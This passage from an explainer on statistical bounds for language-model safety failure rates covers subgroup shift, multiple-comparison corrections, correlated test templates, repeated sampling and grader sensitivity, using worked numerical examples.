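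Because 0.056% is an overall rate, dividing it by a subgroup's share of turns gives the highest rate that subgroup could have. If conversations involving harassment made up 1% of turns and contained all the violations, the rate among them would be 5.6%. OpenAI describes the method as experimental and says its estimates are sometimes significantly biased.

### When use shifts toward a subgroup

The mix of requests can also change after testing. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, argues that two people can experience different failure rates from the same model because they ask it for different things. For example, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one set of reading questions and 55.2% on another. Someone with 90% of their questions from the first set and 10% from the second would get 87% correct answers, and someone with the opposite mix would get 59%.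 *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) found that changing the mix of two reading sets affected Claude Sonnet 4.5 much less than it affected GPT-4o.

The effect on the overall bound has a simple limit if the failure rate within each subgroup stays the same. Let s′_g be the new share of subgroup g, and let r be the largest ratio of new share to old share, s′_g/s_g, in any subgroup. The new overall rate is

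p′ = Σ s′_g p_g = Σ (s′_g/s_g) × s_g p_g ≤ r × p

If a subgroup grows from 1% to 20% of use and no other subgroup grows by a larger factor, r is 20 and the overall bound rises from 0.10% to 2.0%. In the worst case, all the failures are in the growing subgroup, where the failure rate could be 10%, and 20% of 10% is 2%. Since shares add up to 100%, any change in them makes at least one subgroup grow, so r is above 1 and the bound gets looser.

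*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives the same factor for nuclear protection systems, which must shut down a reactor in several kinds of incident. Engineers test these systems on simulated incidents (5,000 for the Sizewell B power station in Britain). The mix of incidents should match how often each kind occurs in operation, which is hard to know for rare kinds.

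In one worked example, a system passes 3,000 tests covering five kinds of incident, and only six of the tests (0.2%) cover the rarest kind. If that kind makes up 10.2% of real incidents, r is 51 and the bound rises to 5.1%. The numerical solution is 4.0%, because six clean tests limit the failure rate for that kind to 39%, while the simple formula gives a limit of 50%. With 300 more clean tests of the rarest kind, the bound would have stayed at or below 0.22% if any one kind's frequency were off by ten percentage points.

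Bishop and Povyakalo also give a formula for test sets with a fixed number of tests per subgroup, which solves the problem with the balanced benchmark. Each subgroup's share of actual use is divided by its number of tests, and the largest result is multiplied by 3 to give the overall bound for actual use. If one hazard category makes up half of actual use and every category has 1,000 tests with no failures, the overall bound is 0.15%. Dividing this by the category's 50% share gives a bound of 0.30% for the category, the same as from its own tests.

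The assumption that failure rates within subgroups are fixed can be wrong even when the topics stay the same. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older model, by up to 76 percentage points. The failure rate within a subgroup can also change if users phrase their requests differently. Kinds of requests missing from the test distribution have an old share of zero, so the ratio has no upper limit. If they grow to 5% of use, the tests cannot support an overall bound below 5%.

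### Worst-case subpopulations

Dividing the whole test set's error bound by the tolerated failure rate gives the share of the smallest subgroup that a claim can cover. With 3,000 clean tests, that share is 10% if the tolerated rate is 1%, and 2% if it is 5%. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) calls a threshold of this kind a certificate of robustness.

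One method estimates the worst average performance in any subpopulation above a given share of the population, without specifying that subpopulation in advance. It also covers combinations of attributes. For a model that predicts doses of the blood thinner warfarin, errors varied much more across combinations of age and race than across either one separately. The method trains a second model to predict the first model's error from chosen attributes, then averages the predicted errors over the part of the population where they are highest. In finance, this kind of average is called conditional value-at-risk.

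If the attributes are detailed enough to separate every failure from every success, the worst subpopulation contains all the failures plus enough successes to reach the required share, and its failure rate is p/s_g. With coarser attributes, the worst-case rate can be lower. But when the test set has no failures, the second model has none to learn from and would estimate a worst-case rate of zero for subpopulations of any size. Dividing the overall bound by the share is a better guide.

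Later work has applied the idea to training and to audits. In *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures*, Atbir, Cherfaoui and colleagues (2026) derive error bounds that a learning algorithm can minimise directly. The bounds hold when the mix of subgroups changes, as long as no subgroup's share grows by more than a chosen factor. This factor plays the same role as r.

In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) let the auditor use the results so far to choose which subgroup to test next, instead of drawing at random from the whole distribution. The auditor bets on finding failures in the chosen subgroup. If every subgroup above a given share of the distribution meets the target, the bets will not make money on average, whatever the order of the tests and whenever the audit stops. The chance of ever reaching 20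 times the original stake is then at most 5%, so an auditor who reaches it can conclude that some subgroup falls short. In their experiments, audits sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 tests.

Passing such an audit is weaker evidence of safety. Zhou and colleagues prove that it certifies every subgroup above the given share only in the limit of a large testing budget, and only if the auditor's strategy would eventually find a failing subgroup if one exists. Random sampling takes many more tests, but its bound, p/s_g, does not depend on anyone's skill at finding weak spots.

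## Correcting for many subgroups

Each bound calculated from a subgroup's own tests has a separate 5% chance of being wrong, unlike bounds obtained by dividing the overall bound by each subgroup's share.

Suppose a model fails on 3% of dangerous requests in each of 20 languages, and a tester runs 100 independent tests per language. The probability of seeing no failures in any one language is 0.97^100, or 4.8%. The probability that this happens in at least one of the 20 is 1 − (1 − 0.048)^20, or 62%. The exact upper bound on the failure rate after 100 tests with no failures is 2.95%, so the tester can then announce that the model fails less than 3% of the time in that language. This is a false certification, meaning a declaration that a subgroup is below the tolerated rate when it is not. The bound's 5% chance of error applies to a language chosen before seeing any results, but here the tester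 chose the language because it had no failures.

How much correction the bounds need depends on which results would have led the tester to make a claim.

### When every subgroup must be clean

If the tester decides beforehand to certify languages only when all 20 have no failures, the bounds need no correction. They hold simultaneously, so the chance that even one is wrong is at most 5%.

The proof is short. Let u_g = 1 − α^(1/n_g) be the uncorrected bound for subgroup g. The tester claims that p_g ≤ u_g for every subgroup, but only after a fully clean result. For this claim to be false, at least one subgroup, say h, must have a true rate above u_h. In that case

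P(all subgroups clean) ≤ P(subgroup h clean) = (1 − p_h)^(n_h) < α

A false claim therefore requires a bad subgroup to pass all its tests, and the bound limits the chance of that to 5%. This holds for any number of subgroups, even if their results depend on each other. In the example with a 3% failure rate everywhere, the chance that all 20 languages have zero failures is less than one in 10^26.

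In *Multiparameter Hypothesis Testing and Acceptance Sampling*, Berger (1980) proved the general result for buyers who accept a product only if it passes a separate test on every property. His example is upholstery fabric, which had to meet nine standards for strength, shrinkage, colourfastness and flammability. Some properties are measurements, others are counts, and several are probably correlated, so a realistic joint model would be very hard to build. The buyer doesn't need one, because each test can run at the full 5% level. The risk of accepting a bad fabric is highest when one property just misses its standard and the others are excellent. For example, if 19 languages are flawless and one fails 3% of the time, the probability of seeing no failures is 4.8%.

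The drawback is that a single failure in any language rules out the claims for all of them. A model with a failure rate of only 0.1% in every language has a 13.5% chance of passing all 2,000 tests. The tester also can't drop a failing language after testing and call the remaining 19 "all clean", because the proof requires the list to be fixed beforehand.

### The joint region

If the subgroups are independent, a fully clean result supports a stronger statement. Its probability is the product of the subgroups' separate probabilities of being clean, and the data reject any combination of rates that makes this product smaller than α. Taking logarithms, the combinations that remain satisfy

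Σ n_g ln(1/(1 − p_g)) ≤ ln(1/α)

When the failure rates are small, this means the expected number of failures in the whole test set, Σ n_g p_g, is at most about 3.

The separate bounds allow all 20 languages to have a rate of 2.95% at the same time, but the joint region allows one language to have that rate only if the other 19 have a rate of zero. The joint region allows at most two languages to have a rate of 1% or more, and if all 20 have the same rate, it is at most 0.15%. The overall rate similarly limits a weighted sum of subgroup rates, but the joint region also works for fixed quotas of tests and doesn't require the subgroups' shares.

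Reliability engineers use the same region for systems tested only in parts. A series system fails if any of its parts fails. *Statistical Reliability Engineering*, by Gnedenko, Pavlov and Ushakov, presents a 1964 result by Mirnyi and Solovyev for such systems. If every part passed all its tests, the upper bound on the system's failure rate is the bound for its least-tested part. For three parts with 100, 500 and 1,000 tests and no failures, the system's bound is 2.95%, the same as if the other two parts could never fail.

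The joint region explains this seemingly too-good result. When failures are rare, the system's failure rate is close to the sum of the parts' rates, and Σ n_g p_g ≤ 3 limits that sum. In the worst case, the whole allowance of 3 goes to the part with the fewest tests, because a smaller n_g allows a larger p_g. Gnedenko and colleagues also explain the result intuitively, by imagining the tested parts assembled into complete systems. There are enough parts for 100 systems, all of which would have worked, and the leftover parts add no information about complete systems.

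The same applies to someone whose work draws on many subgroups. Suppose a job for an AI agent has 20 steps, one from each of 20 task types, and fails if any step fails. If each task type has 100 clean tests and the steps fail independently, the upper bound on the job's failure rate is 2.95%. Combining the 20 separate bounds would give 45%. Gnedenko and colleagues also cover systems with several copies of a part, which correspond to jobs that repeat a type of step. The bound then depends on the task type with the highest ratio of steps to tests. If a job has ten steps of a type with 1,000 clean tests and two of a type with 100, the higher ratio is 2/100, and the bound is 1 − 0.05^0.02, or 5.8%.

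Once a part has failed a test, the smallest sample size is no longer enough to determine the bound on a series system's failure rate. Harris and Soms (1980), in *Bounds for Optimal Confidence Limits for Series Systems*, list several earlier authors who had suggested using only the smallest sample size, and give an example in which the other sample sizes matter. Three parts are tested 10, 12 and 30 times, and only the part tested 12 times fails, three times. At 90% confidence, the bound on the system's failure rate lies between 47.5% and 50%, and the 47.5% comes from the part tested 12 times.

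### When only some subgroups are clean

Usually some subgroups have failures, and the tester still wants to certify those that have none, as in the opening example. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which computes each of the k bounds at error level α/k. By Boole's inequality, the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. So with 20 bounds at 0.25% each, the chance that any of them is wrong is at most 5%, whether or not the subgroups are independent. For a language with no failures in 100 tests, the bound becomes 1 − 0.0025^(1/100), or 5.8%, which holds if the language's true failure rate is 3%.

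For independent subgroups, the Šidák correction uses the slightly larger level 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k). With 20 subgroups, this level is 0.256% instead of 0.25%, which lowers the bound from 5.82% to 5.79%. This small reduction hardly justifies assuming independence.

A tester can also combine Bonferroni with the all-clean rule at no cost. The plan, fixed in advance, is to publish uncorrected bounds if every subgroup is clean and Bonferroni bounds for every subgroup otherwise. The chance of publishing any wrong bound is still at most 5%, for the following reason:

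- Suppose some subgroup's true rate is so high that even its Bonferroni bound would be wrong if it came out clean. A fully clean result is then one of the outcomes in which a Bonferroni bound would be wrong, and those outcomes have a total probability of at most 5%.
- Suppose no subgroup's rate is that high. The Bonferroni bounds are then never wrong, since failures only raise them. Only the uncorrected bounds can be wrong, which requires a fully clean result and a subgroup whose rate is above its uncorrected bound. The earlier proof limits the probability of that to 5%.

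### Holm's procedure

Holm (1979), *A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure*, describes a better method than Bonferroni for a tester who wants a yes-or-no answer on whether each subgroup meets a preset tolerated failure rate, p*. For each subgroup, the tester calculates the probability of a result at least as good as the observed one if the true rate were p*. For a subgroup with no failures, this is (1 − p*)^(n_g). The tester then compares the smallest probability with α/k. If it is no larger, the tester certifies that subgroup and compares the next smallest with α/(k − 1), then α/(k − 2), and so on, stopping at the first probability that exceeds its threshold.

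The table applies this to five languages with a tolerated rate of 2%. Bonferroni compares every language with 1%.

| Language | Tests | Failures | Probability at a true rate of 2% | Holm's threshold | Bonferroni certifies | Holm certifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 400 | 0 | 0.03% | 1% | Yes | Yes |
| Spanish | 220 | 0 | 1.17% | 1.25% | No | Yes |
| Hindi | 205 | 0 | 1.59% | 1.67% | No | Yes |
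| Arabic | 190 | 0 | 2.15% | 2.5% | No | Yes |
| Swahili | 150 | 3 | 65% | 5% | No | No |

Like Bonferroni, Holm's procedure keeps the chance of issuing any false certificate to at most α = 5%. Suppose m of the k subgroups have failure rates at or above the tolerated rate. By Boole's inequality, the chance that at least one of these m has a p-value of α/m or less is at most α. Otherwise, all m p-values exceed α/m. If the procedure reaches one of these m subgroups, at least m subgroups remain at that point, so the threshold is at most α/m and the procedure stops without certifying any of the m.

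In *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, Aickin and Gensler (1996) call Holm's method uniformly better than Bonferroni's and regret that public health researchers have neglected it. For subgroups with no failures, though, Holm's method has an advantage only when subgroup sizes differ. If all subgroups have the same number of tests, those with no failures all have the same p-value, and Holm's method certifies them only when Bonferroni's would.

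Holm also pointed out that the procedure cannot produce smaller confidence sets than Bonferroni. In the example, Spanish is certified as "below 2%" although its Bonferroni bound is 2.07%. The certificate is valid for the tolerated rate the tester chose in advance, and the tester cannot use it to claim a lower rate.

### Testing in a fixed order

Another way to avoid dividing α is to rank the subgroups before testing, for example by number of users. The tester checks each in turn at the full 5% level and stops at the first one that doesn't qualify. The tester can't certify any bad subgroup without certifying the first bad one in the order, and the chance of that is at most 5%.

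At the full significance level, a tolerated failure rate of 2% requires 149 tests without a failure. If the languages are tested in the order English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Swahili, the first four qualify. But if Swahili comes first, its three failures end the procedure and no language qualifies.

*The Fallback Procedure for Evaluating a Single Family of Hypotheses* (Wiens and Dmitrienko, 2005) describes a procedure that depends less on the order. The tester divides α among the subgroups in advance. If a subgroup qualifies, the tester adds its level to the next subgroup's share. If it doesn't, the next subgroup is tested at its own share. With Swahili first and 1% for each language, Swahili doesn't qualify, but English qualifies at 1%, Spanish at 2%, Hindi at 3% and Arabic at 4%.

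### Limiting the proportion of wrong bounds

With hundreds of subgroups, a tester may not need a guarantee that every bound is correct. In 2005 Benjamini and Yekutieli proposed controlling the false coverage rate, which is the average proportion of wrong bounds among those reported. (If the tester reports none, the proportion counts as zero.) If the tester reports R of the k subgroups, each bound uses the level αR/k. On average, at most αR of all k bounds would then be wrong, which is at most a proportion α of the R reported. The full proof for clean subgroups accounts for R being random and requires the subgroups to be independent.

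In the example with 100 tests in each of 20 languages, if only one language is clean, its bound is 5.8%, the same as with Bonferroni. If ten are clean, the bound for each is 3.6%. If all 20 are clean, the level is the full 5% and the bound for each is 2.95%, which matches the result for claims that require every subgroup to be clean.

Real results can also fall between the extremes. In the agent benchmark by Jin and colleagues, the safest system had no failures in 14 of 30 categories. For one of these categories, with five cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 45% without correction, 53% when controlling the false coverage rate, and 72% with Bonferroni correction.

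The weaker guarantee applies to the average over the reported bounds. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) explains that simultaneous 95% intervals also satisfy it, but that intervals can satisfy it without being simultaneous. If a tester certifies 100 subgroups, a few of the certificates can be wrong even when the method works as intended. That may be acceptable for deciding where to look next, but much less so if a hospital relies on each certificate to decide whether to use a system for some group of patients.

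### Subgroups found by searching

The methods so far assume a list of k subgroups. Often there is no list, and someone searches the results for a part of the test set with no failures.

Suppose the model's true failure rate is 0.5% in all 20 languages, again with 100 tests each. About 12 languages will have no failures by chance. If a tester combines them into one group of 1,200 tests, the formula gives a bound of 0.25%, half the true rate. The bound is wrong because the tester built the group by leaving out the languages with failures. With enough attributes to choose from, a tester can nearly always define a large group of inputs that excludes every failure.

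Correcting only for the reported subgroups doesn't solve this. If 100 subgroups each have 30 tests and a true failure rate of 14%, the probability that at least one has no failures is 66%. A tester who finds two such subgroups, reports both and applies Bonferroni with k = 2 gets an upper bound of 11.6%, which is still below the true rate. The correct k is 100, because any of the 100 would have been reported if it had no failures. That gives a bound of 22.4%. Controlling the false coverage rate also requires the full k, because it uses the level αR/k.

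Medical researchers have long had the reverse problem when they search a trial for patients whom a treatment helps or harms unusually strongly. León and Anderson (2026), in *Interpretable subgroup identification across survival and generalized-linear outcomes*, show that picking a subgroup for its extreme result exaggerates the effect in that subgroup and distorts the estimate for the patients outside it. The distortion outside the subgroup applies directly to safety tests, because "every language except Swahili" is a group that someone chose after seeing the Swahili failures.

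One remedy is to fix the list of subgroups before testing. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, recommends that companies running trials with several endpoints specify all endpoints, time points, patient populations and analyses in advance. *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals, quotes the agency as saying that analyses devised after a failed trial can suggest hypotheses but "do not yield definitive results". The agency reasons that a desire for success can influence which analyses people choose.

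The second remedy is fresh data. The tester may search one set of results in any way, as long as the claim rests only on new tests of the subgroup the search finds. Splitting the existing tests into two halves, one for searching and one for confirming, also works but doubles the uncorrected bound. For one final subgroup, splitting gives a tighter bound than a Bonferroni correction when there are more than 20 candidates. With 100 candidates and 300 tests without a failure in each, Bonferroni gives a bound of 2.5%, while confirming a single subgroup with its second 150 tests gives 2.0%. If the tester carries three subgroups forward and wants to certify whichever ones pass, correcting for those three raises the break-even point to 180 candidates.

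The third remedy is a bound that holds simultaneously for every subgroup the search could have returned. In the example with 12 clean languages, the tester could have chosen any of just over a million combinations of the 20 languages. A Bonferroni correction for all of them gives a bound of 1.4%, which is above the true rate of 0.5%. Correcting for all 1,319 subgroups defined by the four attributes discussed earlier raises the bound from 5.8% to 18.4% for a cell with 50 clean tests, and from 0.10% to 0.34% for a hazard category with 3,000.

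Bonferroni ignores the overlap between subgroups, which makes it stricter than necessary here. León and Anderson instead calculate how large the most extreme result in the family is likely to be when the treatment benefits everyone at a specified level. They set the threshold so that the search rarely declares a harmed subgroup in that case. They also rerun the selection on randomly reweighted copies of the data to measure how much selection exaggerates the chosen subgroup's result, and adjust their one-sided bounds accordingly. Reweighting can't measure the sampling error of a subgroup with no failures, because its failure rate is zero in every copy. The binomial bound at a corrected level does account for that error.

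### What the correction costs

A Bonferroni correction is cheap compared with the cost of having subgroups at all. To certify a clean subgroup against a tolerated rate p*, the tester needs (1 − p*)^n ≤ α/k, which gives

n = (ln(1/α) + ln k) / ln(1/(1 − p*))

Dividing this by the number of tests needed without a correction gives the factor 1 + ln k/ln(1/α). The table shows how many more tests the correction requires for a tolerated rate of 1%.

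| Subgroups (k) | Tests in each, uncorrected | Tests in each, Bonferroni | Total, uncorrected | Total, Bonferroni | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 299 | 299 | 299 | 299 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 299 | 528 | 2,990 | 5,280 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 299 | 757 | 29,900 | 75,700 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 299 | 986 | 299,000 | 986,000 | 3.3 |

Testing 100 subgroups separately multiplies the total number of tests by 100, and correcting for multiple comparisons multiplies it by another 2.5. The correction grows slowly with the number of subgroups because each extra test without a failure lowers the chance that a bad subgroup has passed by luck. At a true failure rate of 1%, about 230 more tests cut that chance to a tenth.

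When the number of tests is fixed, the bounds increase by roughly the same factor. For 3,000 tests with no failures, split equally among ten subgroups, the Bonferroni correction raises each subgroup's bound from 0.99% to 1.75%.

### Whether to correct at all

Someone who uses a model only in Swahili may object to any correction, because their risk doesn't depend on how many other languages the tester tried. If they chose Swahili before seeing the results, the uncorrected bound has at most a 5% chance of being wrong for them, whatever the results for the other 19 languages. Holm accepts that researchers can treat unrelated questions separately, but thinks that in most applications people combine the answers into a general picture.

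Correcting also has the odd effect of making the bound for one subgroup depend on how many others were tested. A laboratory that runs 100 clean tests in Swahili and nothing else can report a bound of 2.95%, but if it also checks 19 other languages, it has to report 5.8% for the same Swahili results. It could report 2.95% again by publishing a separate report for each of the 20 languages. There is also no obvious place to stop counting, since the same laboratory may have tested 30 hazard categories and five earlier versions of the model.

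Correction also reduces power, so good subgroups are less likely to qualify. With a tolerated failure rate of 1%, a subgroup whose true rate is 0.1% has a 74% chance of passing all 299 tests that an uncorrected claim requires. Correcting for 100 subgroups raises the requirement to 757 tests and lowers that chance to 47%. As a result, people who speak a minor language may go without a useful system.

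With a 5% error rate for each subgroup, the share of certificates that are false depends on how many subgroups truly meet the bound. Suppose ten of the 20 languages never fail and the other ten fail 3% of the time. On average, the tester certifies 10.5 languages as below 3%, and about one certificate in 22 is false. If only one language never fails and the other 19 fail 3% of the time, nearly half of the certificates are false. If all 20 fail 3% of the time, every certificate is false. A correction makes false certificates rarer, but in the last case any certificate the tester still issues is false.

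People who use test results also don't always have a subgroup in mind before they see them. A company may launch its product in whichever languages had no failures, so a lucky result would mislead its customers in those languages. A regulator who approves the launch is responsible for all of those languages.

In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) correct some of their results for multiple comparisons but not others. They labelled 1,250 prompts and model responses for four kinds of harm. When a prompt was sexual, 24.9% of responses were too, while the corresponding rates for hate, violence and self-harm were between 7.3% and 11.3%. They adjusted the intervals on the differences between categories so that they hold simultaneously, and used Holm's procedure in a separate comparison of six models. The interval for the sexual category's own rate, from 19.3% to 31.5%,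 is an ordinary 95% interval.

Calling one category the worst requires comparing it with all the others, but each category's own rate can be read on its own if the report gives every category's result. A Swahili speaker can therefore rely on an uncorrected bound for Swahili if the tester would have published that result with or without failures. If the tester or the company uses zero-failure results to choose which languages to report or where to launch, the bounds need a correction that counts every language tested.

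## Counting independent tests and missed failures

Every bound so far takes n_g, the number of tests in a subgroup, from the results table. That is safe only if the tests were independent and the scoring caught every failure. Both assumptions are weakest in subgroups. A tester who needs 300 fraud prompts in Swahili will rarely write 300 separate ones, because it is quicker to write a dozen templates and fill in different names, sums and banks. A model that refuses one version of a template will probably refuse the others. A whole benchmark may have hundreds of templates, which is plenty of evidence even if each counts as only one test, but a single category may have only a handful. If all of a category's prompts come from one template, in the worst case they count as a single test, and the bound is 95%.

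### What counts as one test

The same log can give several values of n, depending on what the tester counts as one test. Each choice defines a different failure rate.

| Unit | One failure means | Rate that the bound limits |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled response | The response is harmful | Share of responses that are harmful |
| Prompt, sampled several times | At least one of its responses is harmful | Share of prompts that fail within that many attempts |
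| Template | At least one prompt built from it fails | Share of templates with a failing version |
| Red-teaming campaign | The attacker gets a harmful response by any route | Share of campaigns that succeed |

Kaur gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an early language model. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four prompts on which the model did worse than a fixed refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a two-sided 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But users receive individual responses, and the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones among the 1,640. If one harmful response was enough to flag a prompt, the total could have been from 4 to 20.

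In a red-teaming campaign, an expert tries to provoke harmful output and adapts each prompt to the previous answer. A hundred such prompts count as one test because they are not independent. A second test requires starting again with a different operator or random seed and carrying nothing over. Five campaigns without a success give an upper bound of 45% on the share of campaigns that succeed, however many prompts each contained. Kaur thinks an evaluator is most likely to misuse the formula in their own favour by counting individual prompts.

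Splitting units more finely narrows the bound without adding evidence. In the evaluator check in *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh*, no false alarms on 20 components gave a bound of 13.9%. The evaluator had examined these components at up to three levels of demand, and counting each pair of component and demand level gives 54 cases, also with no false alarms, and a bound of 5.4%. But the other 34 pairs are repeat looks at the same 20 components, and a component that behaves well at one level of demand may well do so at another. The paper bases its safety decision on the 20 components and reports the 54 pairs only as a description. With a tolerated rate of 10%, the evaluator would have passed only if the pairs were used as the unit.

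### Tests that share a template

Let ρ be the correlation between the results of two tests from the same template. At ρ = 0 the tests are independent, and at ρ = 1 all tests from a template have the same result. If ρ is 0.1 and the overall failure rate is 1%, then when one test fails, another from the same template will also fail 10.9% of the time.

When each template supplies m tests, this correlation multiplies the variance of the number of failures by the design effect:

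design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing n by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent tests that would carry about as much information. Suppose a subgroup has 300 tests with no failures, from 12 templates of 25 tests each, with ρ = 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the effective sample size is 88, and the exact formula gives a bound of 3.3%. Treating all 300 tests as independent gives 0.99%. If all the tests from a template always passed or failed together, there would be only 12 independent tests and the bound would be 22%.

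When clusters are large, even a small correlation within them can greatly reduce the effective sample size. *A Cluster Randomized Study of The Safety of Integrated Treatment of Trachoma* describes a drug trial in Mali with a target of 1,500 people per treatment, about 750 in each village. Everyone in a village received the same treatment, but the researchers did not account for this clustering in their sample-size calculation, and they later called the trial "grossly underpowered". With clusters of 750, a correlation of 0.01 gives a design effect of 8.5, so 1,500 people provide about as much information as 177 independent people.

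Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the exact formula, which is meant for a whole number of independent tests, and recommends modelling the dependence directly. The beta-binomial model gives each template its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution with mean p and a spread that depends on ρ. The probability that all m tests from one template pass is then

Π (from i = 0 to m − 1) [1 − p(1 − ρ)/(1 − ρ + iρ)]

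Raising this to the power of the number of templates gives the probability of a clean subgroup. Setting that probability to 0.05 and solving for p in a spreadsheet gives 2.0% for the 12 templates.

### Why the shortcut and the model differ

The fraction in the formula is the weight of each further test on a template. With ρ = 0.1, the first test counts in full, the tenth counts half and the twenty-fifth counts 27%. Later tests count less because a template that has already passed many tests is probably safe. The weights of the 25 tests on each template add up to 12.3, so the 12 templates are equivalent to about 148 independent tests, compared with 88 from the design effect.

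The design effect gives a lower number because it measures variance. Much of the extra variance comes from occasional test sets in which one bad template produces many failures. For a subgroup with no failures, only the probability of seeing none matters, and correlation raises that probability less than it raises the variance.

The beta-binomial answer also depends on the assumed distribution of failure rates across templates. With the same correlation of 0.1, the bound is 2.9% if most templates never fail and the rest fail about 13% of the time. It is 1.1% if a very few templates always fail and all the others share one low rate. Every other distribution with that correlation gives a bound between these two.

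| Correlation (ρ) | Effective-sample-size shortcut | Beta-binomial | Highest bound with that correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99% | 0.99% | 0.99% |
| 0.05 | 2.2% | 1.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 0.3 | 7.9% | 4.0% | 7.8% |
| 0.5 | 12.2% | 6.5% | 12.4% |
| 1 | 22.1% | 22.1% | 22.1% |

The shortcut is therefore less crude as a cautious figure than it looks, because it is close to the worst case at high correlations and above it at low ones. Choosing ρ is harder. Kaur asks evaluators to estimate it from the run or state an upper limit, but a clean run has no failures to estimate it from. The value has to come from other evidence, such as the results of an older model that failed some of the same tests. Without such evidence, the tester can at least publish the number of templates so readers can calculate the 22% figure.

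Sharing templates across subgroups doesn't reduce the number of independent tests within a subgroup if each template supplies only one test to it. In *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a joint exercise by government AI institutes, Vij, Chua and colleagues translated one set of English prompts into nine other languages. Each language has one version of each prompt, so translation adds no clustering within a language. But because the languages share prompts, zero failures in all ten would be far from ten independent confirmations.

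### Sampling the same prompt many times

Language models can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester can also increase n by repeating prompts. Broadwater (2026) did this in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, using about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 categories in AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark whose categories are based on regulations and company policies. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B) answered each prompt three times and then 100 times, with randomness set as low as possible. Some categories with no failures at three answers per prompt had failures at 100.

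A conference version of the study, *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), reports that 81.7% of prompt-model pairs had no failures in three answers. A few pairs produced most of the failures, and several failed all three times. For most prompts, the estimated failure rate stabilized only after about 20 to 50 answers.

Broadwater concludes that testing with few samples understates the risk. A larger experiment suggests that this holds for individual prompts but not for the average. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, Broadwater and Broadwater (2026) ran each of 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts five times on two of the same models, then 150 times in a separate run.

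| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate per response, 5 per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Failure rate per response, 150 per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 5 | 771 (13.5%) | 84 (1.5%) |
| Prompts with at least one failure in 150 | 1,554 (27.3%) | 290 (5.1%) |
| Prompts clean in the first run that failed in the second | 790 of 4,923 (16.0%) | 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) |

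The failure rate per response barely changed, because sampling more answers to the same prompts doesn't change the expected average. But the number of prompts with at least one failure roughly doubled for Qwen and more than tripled for Gemma.

The beta-binomial model describes the Qwen results well, with prompts in place of templates. The five-answer run implies a correlation of about 0.63 between answers to the same prompt. From that, the model predicts that 26% of prompts would fail at least once in 150 answers, against the 27% observed. (The fit for Gemma is worse. It predicts 3.7%, and the experiment found 5.1%.)

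With a correlation that high, repeating prompts adds little to a claim about a category's average failure rate. For a category with five prompts and three clean answers to each, as in Broadwater's shallow run, treating the 15 answers as independent gives an upper bound of 18%, while the beta-binomial model with ρ = 0.63 gives 33%. Running each prompt 100 times with no failures in the 500 answers lowers the beta-binomial bound only to 16%. Fifteen different prompts with one clean answer each would give almost as low a bound, 18%, if the prompts were independent.

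The correlation also makes a bad category more likely to show no failures. A category with a true failure rate of 5% will show no failures in 15 answers 46% of the time if the answers are independent and 67% of the time with this correlation.

Repetition is much more useful for a claim about particular prompts, such as "nobody can get this recipe by asking again". After three clean answers to one prompt, the upper bound on its failure rate is 63%, and after 150 it is 2.0%. Testing a subgroup with one to three samples per prompt can therefore support a statement about average use if there are enough prompts, but it provides very little evidence about what happens when a user keeps retrying a prompt.

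Different prompts are not fully independent either. Broadwater and Broadwater took the clean prompts, those with no failures in five answers, and ranked them by how similar in meaning they were to prompts that had failed. In the deeper run, the most similar tenth failed 2.4 times as often as clean prompts overall for Qwen, and 1.7 times as often for Gemma. They compared each prompt only with prompts from other intent groups, AIR-Bench's sets of prompts with a common purpose, so the link extends beyond rewordings of one request. The 5,694 prompts fall into 314 such groups, an average of 18 each.

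### Failures the grader misses

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for events whenever they report zero. In tests of language models, a second model, called a grader, usually checks for failures by labeling each response as safe or unsafe.

Let q be the grader's sensitivity, the fraction of true failures that it catches. A test shows up as a failure only if the system fails and the grader notices, which has probability qp. A clean result then satisfies (1 − qp)^n = 0.05 at the bound, so

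p = (1 − 0.05^(1/n))/q

If the grader catches a fraction q of failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is the exact bound divided by q. For 300 clean tests, a grader that catches half of all failures doubles the bound from 0.99% to 1.99%. If the grader misses every failure of one kind, q is zero for that kind and the tests put no limit on how often it occurs. False alarms don't affect the bound, because a clean result contains none.

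Broadwater and Broadwater used GPT-4o-mini as their grader, and one of them scored 200 responses by hand and found 96 failures. The grader had caught 73 of them, or 76%, and dividing the 0.99% bound by 76% would raise it to 1.3%. Because the 76% is an estimate from only 96 failures, it needs a bound too. Using a 97.5% bound for both the rate of caught failures and the share the grader catches, as with the uncertain shares earlier, gives about 1.8%.

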